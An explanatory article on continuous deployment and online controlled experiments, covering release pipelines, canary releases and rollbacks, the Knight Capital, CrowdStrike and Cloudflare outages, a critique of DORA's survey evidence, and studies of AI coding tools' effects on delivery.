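# Continuous Deployment and Online Controlled Experiments: What They Improve and What They Miss

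## What are continuous deployment and online experiments?

Continuous deployment is the practice of releasing every software change that passes automated checks to users, often many times a day. In an online controlled experiment, or A/B test, a company gives a changed version of its product to randomly chosen users, leaves other users on the current version, and compares what the two groups do. Large web companies often use the two together on shopping sites, search engines, social networks and, more recently, AI chatbots. Continuous deployment grew out of software engineering and focuses mainly on releasing changes without breaking anything. A/B testing applies the logic of randomised medical trials to judge whether a change was worth making.

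### One change, from code to customers

Suppose an online shop wants a new checkout button. A programmer writes the code and adds it to the shop's shared code base, a recorded change called a commit. The commit starts a deployment pipeline, an automated sequence that turns the source code into an installable package and runs a series of checks on it. Jez Humble, who helped to develop the idea at the consultancy ThoughtWorks, describes the stages in Continuous Delivery's *Patterns*. The first stage takes only a few minutes and tests small pieces of the code. If it fails, the team must fix the fault at once, and nobody adds more work until they have. Slower, broader tests follow, one of which might use a web browser to make an entire purchase and check that the order arrives. The pipeline builds the package only once, so customers eventually receive the same version that it tested.

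The code can now go to the shop's live servers, but customers need not see it yet. The programmer has wrapped the button in a feature flag, a setting that determines which of two pieces of code runs. *Flipping Out*, by engineers at the photo-sharing site Flickr, shows how to do this with one "if" statement, which runs the new code when the setting is true and the old code when it is false. Engineers can then launch a feature by changing a single word, even months after putting its code on the servers.

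The button could follow the same route as a feature in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017), where an invented team first switches the feature on for its own staff. The team then opens it to a random 1% of users and watches engagement and revenue among users with and without the feature for signs of trouble. In a staged rollout like this, a change goes to a small share of users or machines first, and the team widens it if nothing goes wrong. Engineers often call the first step a canary release. The first stage can also be a group of machines. At Instagram, the release script began with a canary, went on to the full deployment, and counted the rollout as a failure if more than 1% of machines could not install the new code.

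If the button freezes the page for some customers, the shop performs a rollback, returning them to the earlier version. With a flag, the shop can do this by changing one setting. In 2005, Humble's team used another method, called blue-green deployment, which runs two versions side by side so that operators can switch between them with less than a second of downtime. A rollback restores the earlier software but doesn't undo all the effects of the newer version, such as corrupted data. Flickr's engineers let only their own developers switch on unfinished features because of this risk.

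Suppose the new button works for the first 1% of customers. The shop still does not know whether it is better than the old one, so it runs an A/B test. Half the customers, the control group, keep the old button, and the other half, the treatment group, get the new one. In *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook by experimenters from Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn, Kohavi, Tang and Xu set two conditions on the assignment. A customer must get the same version on every visit, and knowing one customer's group must not help predict another's. Software usually meets both conditions by calculating the group from the customer's ID. Given enough customers, the two groups are then alike in everything but the button, so a difference in behaviour too large to be explained by chance is evidence that the button caused it.

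The shop also has to agree on a deciding metric, such as completed purchases per customer. Practitioners call this the overall evaluation criterion. If the treatment group does better on it, the shop sets the flag to true for everyone and deletes the old code. Otherwise, it gives everyone the old button.

Canary releases and A/B tests, as Hodgson describes them, are easy to confuse because they use the same switch and the team watches much the same figures in both. A canary release checks whether a new version causes harm, and the team releases it to more users once it is confident that there is none. An A/B test measures which version is better, so it needs a fairly large group of users and enough time to gather them, which Hodgson puts at anything from hours to weeks.

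### Integration, delivery and deployment

Readers often confuse continuous deployment with two older practices, continuous integration and continuous delivery. In continuous integration, programmers frequently merge their work into a shared code base, and automated builds and tests run on the result. The software author Martin Fowler notes in *Continuous Delivery* (2013) that this takes place in the development environment. Continuous delivery extends the automation so that the business can release the current version at any time, though it may choose to wait. Continuous deployment removes that choice by automatically releasing every commit that passes the checks. O'Reilly's *Continuous Deployment* describes this as removing the last human bottleneck.

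Instagram removed the human step from its releases gradually. By then, an engineer running a normal release only had to answer "yes" to a script's prompts to accept the suggested commit, start the canary, and continue the rollout to everyone. The engineers let an automation program answer the prompts instead, at first only while they watched it from their desks, and later without supervision.

Some companies have good reasons to stop at continuous delivery. Humble, writing on the website Continuous Delivery (2010), cites software tied to a hardware change and packaged products whose makers do not want to support many versions at once. Kohavi, Tang and Xu add flight-control software, which cannot change without separate approval from the US aviation regulator. Humble also concedes that "continuous release" might have been a more accurate name for continuous deployment, since a team can continuously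 deploy code to places where users won't encounter it.

### Releasing safely and choosing well

A company can be good at releasing changes without knowing which were worth releasing. The shop could send its button through the pipeline, see no errors, and leave it in place for years. Sales would vary with the season, prices and advertising, so nobody could tell what effect the button had.

A company can also run A/B tests without frequent releases, since a test requires two versions and a way to divide people between them at random. Kohavi, Tang and Xu list e-mail and desktop applications among the places where companies run experiments, and a shop that updates its website twice a year can still test two versions of a newsletter. But changes that are quick to make and withdraw are easier to try on real users, and in the same chapter Kohavi, Tang and Xu include ease of change among the conditions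 for useful experiments.

### From feared releases to fifty a day

Before 2010, releases were rare and unpleasant for many software teams. In *Continuous delivery*, the book that gave the practice its name, Humble and Farley (2010) open with an imagined case that they consider all too common. A one-line fix would stop a company losing money every day, but the last release took a weekend of work until 3 a.m., and the person who did it quit soon afterwards. They report that many organisations needed weeks or months to get a change to users, and that release cycles of more than a year were "not unknown". Humble's first deployment on the project that led to the pipeline took a whole weekend, and by 2005 the team had cut that to less than an hour.

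There were exceptions well before then. In the foreword to the same book, Fowler recalls that in the late 1990s he visited a team at a Swiss insurance company that put its software into production every night. But the idea reached a wide audience in 2009, through two accounts by engineers who already worked this way.

*10 deploys per day* (Allspaw and Hammond, 2009), the slides for a conference talk from Flickr, starts from the problem that the business requires change but change causes most outages. A company can discourage change to keep its systems stable, or it can make change safe enough to happen as often as the business needs. Flickr did the latter, using a one-step process for building and deploying, small frequent changes, feature flags, and metrics that programmers and operations staff could all see. Nearly half the talk concerned trust between those two groups and how to respond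 to failures without assigning blame.

The other account described IMVU, a virtual world and chat service. Startup Lessons Learned's *Continuous deployment and continuous learning* (2009) quotes IMVU engineer Timothy Fitz, who wrote that the company deployed new code fifty times a day on average. The automated tests took nine minutes on 30 to 40 machines, and copying the code to the live servers took another six. Because one change could be tested while the previous one was being copied, a new version could go live every nine minutes.

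This required very reliable tests. IMVU had about 15,000 of them and ran the full set around 70 times a day, according to another passage by Fitz in jmason.ie's *Continuous deployment* (2009). That is roughly a million test runs a day, so even if each test gave a false alarm only once in a million runs, the company could expect about one a day. *Buildbot and Intermittent Tests* confirms that any test failure at IMVU kept a change off the live site.

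The software tester Michael Bolton was less impressed. He and a colleague, James Bach, each tried IMVU for less than half an hour and published a long list of faults in DevelopSense's *50 Deployments A Day and The Perpetual Beta* (2009). The sign-up page rejected valid details. Music started at random and at full volume, and the mute button did nothing. Someone from IMVU conceded in the comments that the product had far more bugs than the company would like. They said continuous deployment kept old faults from coming back but did not by itself produce high-quality software, so new features also went through human checks, a gradual rollout and A/B tests. Bolton accepted only part of this, and pointed out in a follow-up on DevelopSense (2009) that failing to find returning faults in tests does not prove there are none.

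Both sides had a point. IMVU built the pipeline to stop changes that failed an existing test, and it did. It seems that either nobody had written a test for the mute button or fixing it was a low priority. Another commenter noticed that IMVU's users seemed to love the product anyway.

### Web experiments, then and now

Web companies were running experiments a decade before these accounts appeared. In 1998 Greg Linden, an early engineer at Amazon, built a prototype that recommended products based on what was already in a shopper's cart. According to O'Reilly's *A/B Testing*, a senior marketing executive strongly opposed it, fearing that it would distract people from paying. Linden was told to stop the project, but someone ran a simple experiment anyway, and Kohavi (2012) described it in conference slides as "wildly successful". The objection was reasonable, and no one could have determined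 by argument alone whether the extra sales would outweigh the abandoned carts.

Google ran its first A/B test in 2000, to find the best number of search results to show on a page, according to The Conversation's *A/B testing*. In 2008, it had between 50 and 200 tests running at any time. By 2010, the company evaluated almost every change that might affect users, from page layouts to machine-learning algorithms, according to a paper by its researchers quoted in Google Operating System's *More About Google's Experiments* (2010).

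In 2008, Microsoft ran an early test on about 900,000 British visitors to its MSN home page. For the treatment group, the link to the Hotmail e-mail service opened in a new tab instead of replacing the home page. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reports that users in this group who opened Hotmail clicked 8.9% more on the home page, while most changes moved such figures by less than 1%. Microsoft found much the same in a 2010 test on 2.7 million Americans before making the change worldwide. Testing at its search engine Bing grew quickly once the company's software allowed one user to take part in several experiments at the same time, because experiments no longer needed separate groups of users. By 2017, about 80% of proposed changes to Bing went through an experiment first.

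Kohavi and Thomke named five companies that each ran more than 10,000 experiments a year at that time: Amazon, Booking.com, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. The most recent survey of the field, *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), comes from a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users usually run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, and cites published figures of more than 25,000 for Booking.com, about 100,000 for Microsoft and "hundreds of thousands" for Meta. These numbers come largely from the companies, which may count experiments differently, so they are better as a guide to scale than as a ranking. Experiments typically last from three days to three months, and an earlier survey of 13 organisations found that most lasted two weeks or less.

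### What counts as better

The case for both practices rests on the claim that faster feedback gives better outcomes. Fowler argues that smaller deployments leave less to go wrong, and that early contact with users guards against the biggest risk in software, building something that nobody finds useful. Humble and Farley promise both higher quality and delivery within minutes or hours. All three write from long experience of helping companies work this way, so they are better placed to describe what is possible than what happens on average.

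How far the claim holds depends on what "better" means. It can mean that the software works, so the new button appears, takes the payment and does not slow the page. Automated tests, staged rollouts and rollbacks help achieve this, and DORA, a research programme now at Google Cloud, surveys software teams about it. "Better" can also mean that a chosen metric rises, so that customers with the new button complete more purchases than customers with the old one. An A/B test measures this difference directly.

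Improvement can also mean that people are better off, which is harder to see from the shop's records. Suppose the new button remembers the customer's card and completes the order in one tap. Purchases go up, but the deciding metric doesn't distinguish between customers who would otherwise have given up on a tedious form and customers who would have changed their minds while filling it in and been glad later.

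People who run experiments often move from the second meaning to the third without saying so. Kohavi, Tang and Xu give the number of days a user is active as an example of a deciding metric, and call an increase in it "a great outcome", although the user might be coming back for good or bad reasons. They do warn that a company judging by revenue alone could end up covering its site with advertisements.

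In 2008 Google tested two versions of a "plus" box that opened to show a company's share price. The slightly bolder one drew many more clicks, but Ben Gomes, a senior engineer there, could not say whether this was an improvement or a distraction. Google had still not decided which box was better when The Financial Express reported the test in *Google tests what a difference a few pixels make*.

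## Why might smaller releases do less damage?

Fowler claims that smaller deployments leave less to go wrong. This is true of any single release but less obvious over a year, because a company that ships its changes in small pieces also makes many more releases. Most of the advantage comes after a fault appears. A small release makes the fault easier to find and undo, and a staged rollout limits how many people it affects.

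### Fifty changes, together or one at a time

Suppose each change has a 2% chance of containing a fault, regardless of whether the others do. A release with one change then fails 2% of the time. A release with fifty changes works only if all fifty do, which has a probability of 0.98^50, or about 36%, so it fails about 64% of the time.

The team still has the same number of faults to deal with. Fifty changes contain one fault on average, however the team ships them.

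| Changes per release | Chance that a release fails | Releases needed for 50 changes | Expected failed releases | Expected faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 18% | 5 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 50 | 64% | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |

The team that ships one change at a time has slightly more failed releases, because a large release sometimes contains two or more faults and still counts as one failure. But its failures are much easier to diagnose and fix. If a release of one change fails, the team knows where to look and can withdraw that change alone. When a release of fifty changes fails, any of them could be at fault, and a rollback removes about 48 sound changes along with the faulty ones. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from Google's guide to running reliable services, also argues for small releases because they take less work to roll back.

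Nobody seems to know exactly how much harder a failed deployment is to diagnose when it contains more changes. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026), a computer simulation of software teams, assumes that each extra change adds 10% to the average diagnosis time. On that assumption, a release of fifty changes takes almost six times as long to diagnose as a release of one.

Real changes are not fully independent. Two changes that each work alone can fail when combined, and fifty changes contain 1,225 possible pairs. Releasing them one at a time reveals which change completed a bad combination, though it doesn't prevent the combination, since all fifty end up live together.

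The arithmetic also makes quality harder to measure. *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, by Harvey, defines the change fail rate as the share of deployments that need immediate intervention. In the example above, a team could cut this rate from 64% to 2% by splitting up its releases, without writing better code. A falling rate therefore cannot prove on its own that quality has improved, which matters for DORA's survey finding that speed and stability go together.

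Alenezi's simulation includes a case of this. A simulated team with weak tests and infrequent releases adopts AI agents that repair failed builds, help with diagnosis and make deployments more frequent. The average deployment shrinks from 10.7 changes to 6.7, and the change fail rate drops from 23.5% to 16.7%, but failed deployments per week only fall from 0.85 to 0.81. Most of the drop in the rate comes from dividing a similar number of failures by more deployments.

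Alenezi recommends that studies report failures per week alongside the usual rate. Reporting both would have exposed the problem here, although the table shows that failures per week can also rise a little when batches shrink. Faults per change shipped would measure quality better, but a team can count only the faults it has found.

### How many people, how badly, for how long

A simple model of the damage from a faulty release multiplies three quantities:

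damage = users exposed × severity × time until detection and reversal

Google engineers use a similar calculation to rank risks for their customers. In *Know thy enemy*, Brown adds the time needed to detect a failure to the time needed to repair it, then multiplies the sum by the expected number of failures per year and the percentage of users affected. The result is the expected number of bad minutes per year. Brown warns against treating it as precise, since the inputs are often guesses, and asks only that they be right to within about a factor of ten.

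In this model, small batches mainly reduce the time, while staged rollouts reduce the number of users exposed. Suppose a million people are using the online shop when its new checkout button freezes the page, and the team needs 30 minutes to notice and reverse the change. If everyone has the new button, customers face a total of 30 million minutes of frozen checkout, compared with 300,000 if only 1% have it. The fault is just as bad for each person affected, but the total damage is a hundredth as large. In Google's example, a new version that fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic produces an overall error rate of 1%.

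Both calculations assume that the team notices the fault equally quickly whether it reaches a few users or all of them. This is reasonable for a frozen page but much less reasonable for a rare fault. Suppose the new button charges one customer in 10,000 twice, the shop handles a million purchases a day, and the team's alarm goes off after 20 complaints. If every affected customer complains at once, the alarm goes off in about five hours with a full release and in 20 days with a 1% release. Twenty customers have paid twice in either case, so the staged rollout reduces only the harm done between the alarm and the rollback.

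Few teams could wait 20 days anyway. Google says that a team deploying 20 times a day needs much shorter canary releases than one deploying weekly, and strongly advises against running several at once because their effects can mix. Very frequent releases therefore leave less time to watch each one. Timing also matters because slow code may cause trouble only under heavy load and pass a canary release run in the middle of the night.

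### What a rollback needs

A rollback limits damage only if the fault shows quickly, someone is watching a signal that reveals it, and the team can restore the earlier state.

Even a severe fault can be hard to see when the figures combine the old and new versions. In Google's example, the new version fails a fifth of its requests, but the errors are barely visible on a graph of all traffic. They become obvious only when engineers plot the two versions separately. Google suggests watching no more than about a dozen measures, chosen because they reflect problems that users would notice. If the limits on these measures are too strict, false alarms may lead operators to ignore the canary or switch it off.

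Reinstalling the old code does not repair corrupted data, as Flickr's engineers knew. It also does not recover money that has left an account, make leaked data private again, or undo what somebody has done on a chatbot's advice.

Three outages show what happens when these conditions fail. The evidence for one comes from a regulator, and most of the evidence for the other two comes from the companies responsible. The companies' reports are unusually detailed, but they may be biased because the companies had reputations to repair.

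### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the SEC, describes how a botched software release cost Knight more than $460 million. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had written code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. From 27 July it installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked. That server still contained a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched that function on. When flagged orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started the old function.

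The function was supposed to stop once it had filled an order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares and never retested the rest of the function, so it kept sending orders. Over 45 minutes, Knight's system sent millions of orders while processing 212 from customers, and traded more than 397 million shares.

At about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight began sending e-mails that named the error, and it sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees saw large holdings building up, but their monitoring tool could not stop the orders. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but those servers still had the old function, so further orders triggered it there too.

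Most of the damage came from the failed attempt to reverse the release and the lack of an automatic stop. Knight was not releasing unusually often, and it had installed the new code in stages. The staging gave no warning because the exchange's programme had not begun and no flagged orders had arrived. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode.

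Even a perfect rollback would not have cancelled the trades already made. Knight lost about $10 million on average for each minute the fault ran, so the most valuable control would have been a way to halt trading immediately, before anyone had diagnosed the fault.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers' machines a small file describing suspicious behaviour to look for, and millions of the machines crashed.

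CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a missing value. This type of file had 21 fields, but the software on each machine supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files accepted anything in the last field, so the missing value didn't matter. The new file required a comparison with that value, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read it.

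The company had some reason for confidence, because the file had passed an automatic check and four earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble. But the check contained an error, and none of the earlier files had used the 21st field, so they had not tested it.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file still affected about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows devices. The damage was severe because many of these machines belonged to organisations that run critical services.

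Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but did not fix those that had already crashed. GeekWire reported that the remedy was to start the machine in Windows' safe mode and delete the file. On 29 July, ten days after the release, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

This outage spread widely because CrowdStrike had not released the update in stages, and it lasted a long time because reversing the update failed. The company already released its main software in stages, beginning with its own staff, but not these files, which it used to respond quickly to new attacks. It did not promise staged releases for them until after the outage.

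A canary release would very probably have caught the fault, because crashes are among the easiest faults to notice. If the file had gone to 1% of the affected machines for the same 78 minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, though those 85,000 would still have needed repair.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare's network carries traffic for many websites, whose visitors see error pages when it fails. On 18 November 2025 it had its worst outage since 2019. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the company's chief executive, Prince (2025), attributes the outage to a small change in database permissions. The change caused duplicate entries in a file that helps Cloudflare recognise automated visitors. The file grew past a fixed limit, and the software that read it failed.

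The first errors reached Cloudflare's customers at 11:28 UTC, and an automatic test detected the problem three minutes later. The main repair came at 14:30, about three hours after detection, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

A staged rollout contributed to the delay. Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, but every five minutes the database produced a new file that went to the entire network. The file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, so the whole network repeatedly failed and recovered. Engineers suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, hosted elsewhere, went down by coincidence. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) adds that the company's security controls kept staff from using some of the tools they needed.

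A second outage happened on 5 December, while engineers were gradually rolling out a security fix. They noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the fix, so they switched the tool off through a system that sends settings to every server within seconds. This triggered an old bug. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the failure affected customers who account for about 28% of its traffic. Automatic alerts again caught the problem within three minutes, but this time engineers quickly identified the change that caused it, and the outage was over in 25 minutes. The comparison is rough because the two faults were different, but detection took almost the same time in both outages, and most of the difference in duration came from how long it took to find the cause.

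The November fault reached Cloudflare's whole network because the change wasn't released in stages, and it stayed there because reversing it was slow. The size of the change did not protect the network. Cloudflare already released ordinary software to employees first, then to growing shares of customers, and rolled it back automatically if something looked wrong. The company had not applied the same rules to settings and data files, which can break a network as badly as code can.

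By May 2026 Cloudflare had extended staged rollouts to these as well. The company predicts that its system would now catch the November fault after it had reached only a small percentage of traffic. Staged releases can still be frequent, and Cloudflare deployed one of its main systems more than 50 times in a week. Customers on the free plan get many changes first, so they bear more of the risk, which helps protect paying customers.

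Staging has a drawback for security companies, because a protective update that spends an hour in a canary release leaves most customers unprotected for that hour. In November, Prince said it was critical to send out the bot-detection file rapidly because attackers change their tactics quickly. A month later, after the second outage, Cloudflare had concluded that near-instant deployment was useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

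## What does DevOps research show?

Outage reports show how particular releases went wrong, but learning whether teams that release often do better on average requires comparing many teams. Most evidence of this kind comes from DORA's surveys. DORA studies DevOps, a set of practices that help the people who write software work more closely with the people who run it. DORA's best-known claim is that teams need not choose between speed and stability, because the teams that release most often also have the lowest failure rates. The surveys show that many teams manage both, but they are much weaker evidence that releasing more often makes a team more stable.

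Gene Kim, one of DORA's founders, recalls in the foreword to its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that he began the research in 2013 with Nicole Forsgren and Jez Humble. The research program became part of Google Cloud in 2018. Humble had already co-written the book that named continuous delivery, so the team included an advocate of the practice it was studying. Google also sells cloud services to the kind of company that DORA surveys. Both facts are reasons to look for independent evidence, though neither makes the results wrong.

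### How DORA measures software teams

In June and July 2025, 4,867 people from more than 100 countries answered DORA's yearly survey. DORA invites people through blog posts, email and social media, and asks them to share the invitation. It also uses a recruitment panel to reach industries and groups that would otherwise be under-represented. Respondents estimate five measures of their software delivery by choosing from broad ranges.

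| Metric | What it measures | Group | Middle answer in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time for changes | Time from committing code to running it live | Throughput | One day to one week |
| Deployment frequency | How often releases happen | Throughput | Once a week to once a month |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to restore service after a bad release | Throughput | One hour to one day |
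| Change fail rate | Share of releases that need immediate repair or reversal | Instability | 8% to 16% |
| Rework rate | Share of releases that are unplanned and fix a fault users met | Instability | 8% to 16% |

The typical respondent is a long way from continuous deployment. Only about 16% said that their organisation deploys on demand, several times a day.

DORA advises teams to measure one application at a time, but it asks respondents how often their *organisation* deploys. A company with a hundred applications could release something several times a day even if it updated each application only once a week.

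DORA analyses the answers with several statistical methods. Factor analysis checks whether answers to different questions rise and fall together closely enough to be treated as measures of one quantity, such as throughput. Cluster analysis groups respondents who gave similar answers. Another model estimates how an outcome, such as burnout, differs between people who have similar experience and workplaces but differ in, for example, how much they use AI.

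### Fast and stable at once

The research reached a wide audience through *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018), a book based on more than 23,000 survey responses from over 2,000 organisations. It reports that good software delivery predicts an organisation's profitability, market share and productivity, and that the best teams are faster and more stable than the rest. In 2017, high performers had new code running within an hour, while low performers took a month or more, according to Security Boulevard's *“Accelerate” Review* (2018).

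DORA often expressed such gaps as ratios. The 2017 figures below come from the trade publication TechBeacon and from a talk by DORA's researchers on the publisher IT Revolution's site. The 2019 figures come from New Relic (2019), which sells monitoring software.

| Measure | 2017, high compared with low performers | 2019, elite compared with low performers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of deployments | 46 times as many | 208 times as many |
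| Lead time | 440 times faster | 106 times faster |
| Recovery time | 96 or 170 times faster | 2,604 times faster |
| Change fail rate | One-fifth | One-seventh |

These ratios are unstable. For 2017, the talk gives a recovery time ratio of 96, while TechBeacon gives 170. From 2017 to 2019, the gap in lead time shrank to about a quarter, while the gap in recovery time grew at least fifteenfold. One reason is that the 2019 comparison uses a smaller top group. CloudBees' *2018 Accelerate* (2018) reports that DORA first separated out "elite" performers in 2018, when they made up 7% of the sample.

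Part of each gap also comes from the method, because cluster analysis groups teams by the same measures that the table then compares. If researchers grouped people by height, the tallest group would be much taller than the shortest, and we would learn little from the ratio between them.

The fastest group often has the lowest failure rate too, which is more informative because cluster analysis doesn't require it. Among DORA's 2023 groups, as listed by DZone, the change fail rate was 64% for low performers, 15% for medium, 10% for high and 5% for elite. But the largest difference, between low and medium, separated two groups that reported the same lead times and deployment frequency. Some of the remaining link between speed and failure rate may be arithmetic, because dividing the same changes among more releases lowers the rate.

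The pattern has been uneven since the first study, in 2014. The change fail rate did not move with the other metrics in that study, so the researchers left it out of their definition of performance. That left deployment frequency, lead time and recovery time, as Harvey (2026) explains in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*. DORA regarded recovery time as a measure of stability at the time, but reclassified it as a measure of throughput in 2024. By today's definitions, the 2014 result linked three measures of throughput with one another. Security Boulevard reports that the same three measures were associated with profitability, market share and productivity.

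In DORA's 2024 report, the medium group had a lower change fail rate than the high group. DX (2024), a company that sells tools for measuring developers' work, points out that DORA had to choose whether to rank frequent releases or fewer failures higher. DORA gave the higher rank to the group that released more often. DORA (2024) still reported that the best teams did well on all four of the metrics then in use.

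In 2025, DORA replaced the ranking with seven types of team, based also on answers about burnout, friction at work and product performance. Two types, covering 40% of respondents, combined above-average speed with low instability. This is good evidence that a team can be both fast and stable, though DORA goes further and calls it powerful evidence that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth. However, another 15% of respondents belonged to stable teams that released slowly, produced good products and reported little burnout.

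DORA cites a third type of team, with 7% of respondents, as a warning against speed without stability, but the example doesn't fit because DORA describes these teams as slow and unstable.

### Do frequent releases cause the difference?

The survey could find that frequent releases and stability go together even if releasing often had no effect on stability. A well-run company with modern software would probably release often and rarely break anything, while a tangled old system makes releases both slow and risky. Good management or good code would then explain both the release frequency and the stability.

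How DORA recruits people could make the link look even stronger. Its invitation spreads through blogs and professional networks, so it is likely to reach people who care about DevOps. If people whose teams succeeded with DevOps are more likely to answer than people whose teams gave it up, the survey will exaggerate its benefits. The panel makes the sample more varied, but DORA can't use it to find out who ignored the invitation.

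The same person also reports the supposed cause and the outcome. Someone who is happy at work may give generous estimates of everything, including the failure rate and the company's success. Even sincere estimates can be badly wrong. DORA itself cites a 2025 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which AI tools slowed programmers down by 19% while the programmers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient.

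This problem is especially serious for DORA's work on AI. DORA measures AI adoption by combining how much people rely on AI, how readily they turn to it and how much they trust its output. People who trust AI-written code will probably also rate their team's code highly, whatever its actual quality.

DORA answers some of these objections in its chapters on method. Its researchers diagram their causal assumptions so that critics can see and dispute them. They use the diagram to identify shared causes, such as experience, resources and stable priorities, and adjust for them in their model. They also test whether the diagram fits the survey data. The model starts from the assumption that any effect is probably small, which makes the researchers less likely to mistake a chance pattern for a real effect. They describe the results as "principled comparisons" and acknowledge the limits of non-experimental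 data.

These are sensible precautions, and publishing them makes the work easier to criticise. They deal best with chance and with common causes that the survey measures, but they cannot remove the influence of a cause that nobody asked about or of a respondent's general optimism. A good fit doesn't show that a causal diagram is correct, since different diagrams can fit the same answers equally well. DORA demonstrates its method on invented data. The method recovers the right answer there because the researchers built the data from the diagram they were testing, and they acknowledge that real data are messier.

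DORA sometimes drops this cautious wording in its summary of results, where it writes that AI adoption "improves" throughput and "increases" instability. A survey taken at one point in time cannot establish that AI adoption caused either change.

Changing definitions also make it harder to compare years. Until 2023, for example, recovery time could include outages that had nothing to do with a release, such as a power failure at a data centre. The groups change as well, because DORA recalculates them from each year's answers. The analyst firm RedMonk, which counts Google among its clients, argues in *DORA 2025* (2025) that companies were always wrong to treat the groups as fixed targets. It also doubts that employees will admit to an employer that their own effectiveness is slipping. DORA agrees that rankings are a poor use of its figures, and recommends that teams compare each application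 with its own past results.

### Evidence from company and project records

Records of releases and faults avoid the problem of optimistic answers. In 2011 Mozilla began releasing a new version of its Firefox browser every six weeks, instead of at much longer intervals. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh et al., 2012) compared versions from before and after the change. With the shorter cycle, users did not encounter significantly more bugs after a release, and developers fixed bugs faster, but the browser tended to crash sooner after people opened it. A six-week cycle is still far slower than continuous deployment.

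Savor and colleagues (2016) studied much faster releases in *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA*. OANDA is a currency-trading firm. They report that an engineering team could grow 20-fold and its code base 50-fold without harming productivity or quality, even though growth usually makes software harder to manage. But the study had no comparable company that grew without continuous deployment, and some of its authors worked at the companies they described.

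Continuous integration takes place before any release. *Quality and Productivity Outcomes Relating to Continuous Integration in GitHub* (Vasilescu and colleagues, 2015) used the records of open-source projects. Projects that adopted the practice accepted more contributions from outsiders, with no visible loss of code quality.

All three studies found that work got faster with little or no loss of quality. This is more modest than DORA's claim that the fastest teams are also the most stable, and probably safer to rely on. However, project teams choose when to adopt these practices and often change other things at the same time.

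*DevOps Capabilities, Practices, and Challenges* (Senapathi, Buchan and Osman, 2019) describes a New Zealand company that makes financial software for small businesses. After the company adopted DevOps, its releases rose from about 30 a month to an average of 120. During the same period, it also moved to a new hosting provider, rewrote large parts of its product and placed operations engineers inside the product teams, and any of these changes could have made releases easier.

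The evidence for the benefits comes from interviews with six employees, held about a year after the change began. They also described better communication between programmers and operations staff. The fourfold increase shows that the company could release more often, but not whether the share of releases that failed rose or fell.

### When AI writes the code

AI coding tools provide a new test of DORA's claim because they help teams write more code without necessarily improving how they test and release it. In DORA's 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability (Harvey and DeBellis, 2024, *Highlights from the 10th DORA report*). Respondents who used more AI still reported better documentation, better code and faster reviews. Harvey and DeBellis suggest that these gains did not improve releases because teams neglected basics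 such as small batches and thorough testing.

By 2025, 90% of respondents used AI at work, and DORA found that the result for throughput had reversed. People who had adopted AI more fully now reported higher throughput, but they still reported more instability. Of the ten outcomes DORA examined, only individual effectiveness was more strongly linked to AI adoption than instability was.

The two years' figures can't be directly compared because the 2025 survey used a new measure of AI adoption and reported effects on a different scale, and DORA does not follow the same people from year to year. DORA suggests that better tools and another year of practice explain the reversal, but its survey data can't rule out a change in who answered.

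DORA found no sign that instability did less harm among heavy AI users. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. DORA checked for a difference because a team might accept more failures if AI also helped it repair them quickly.

The AI results also complicate the older claim about speed. If speed itself made software stable, higher throughput with AI should have brought fewer failures. The results fit better with the idea that good tests, small batches and easy rollbacks make software more stable and also speed up releases. This interpretation relies on survey correlations, which have the weaknesses described above, but it matches the reasons DORA's researchers give.

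The 2025 survey also covers an earlier generation of tools, when 61% of respondents never used AI agents, which can change code with little supervision. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides more recent evidence from about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. It compares changes at firms after they adopted AI tools with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted them. This accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as consistently good management, but assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

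After firms adopted agents, their programmers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more batches of changes for review. The firms completed only slightly more tasks, and the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Chen and Stratton can rule out a rise of more than 12%. Much of the extra code got held up in review. Reviews took longer and produced more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

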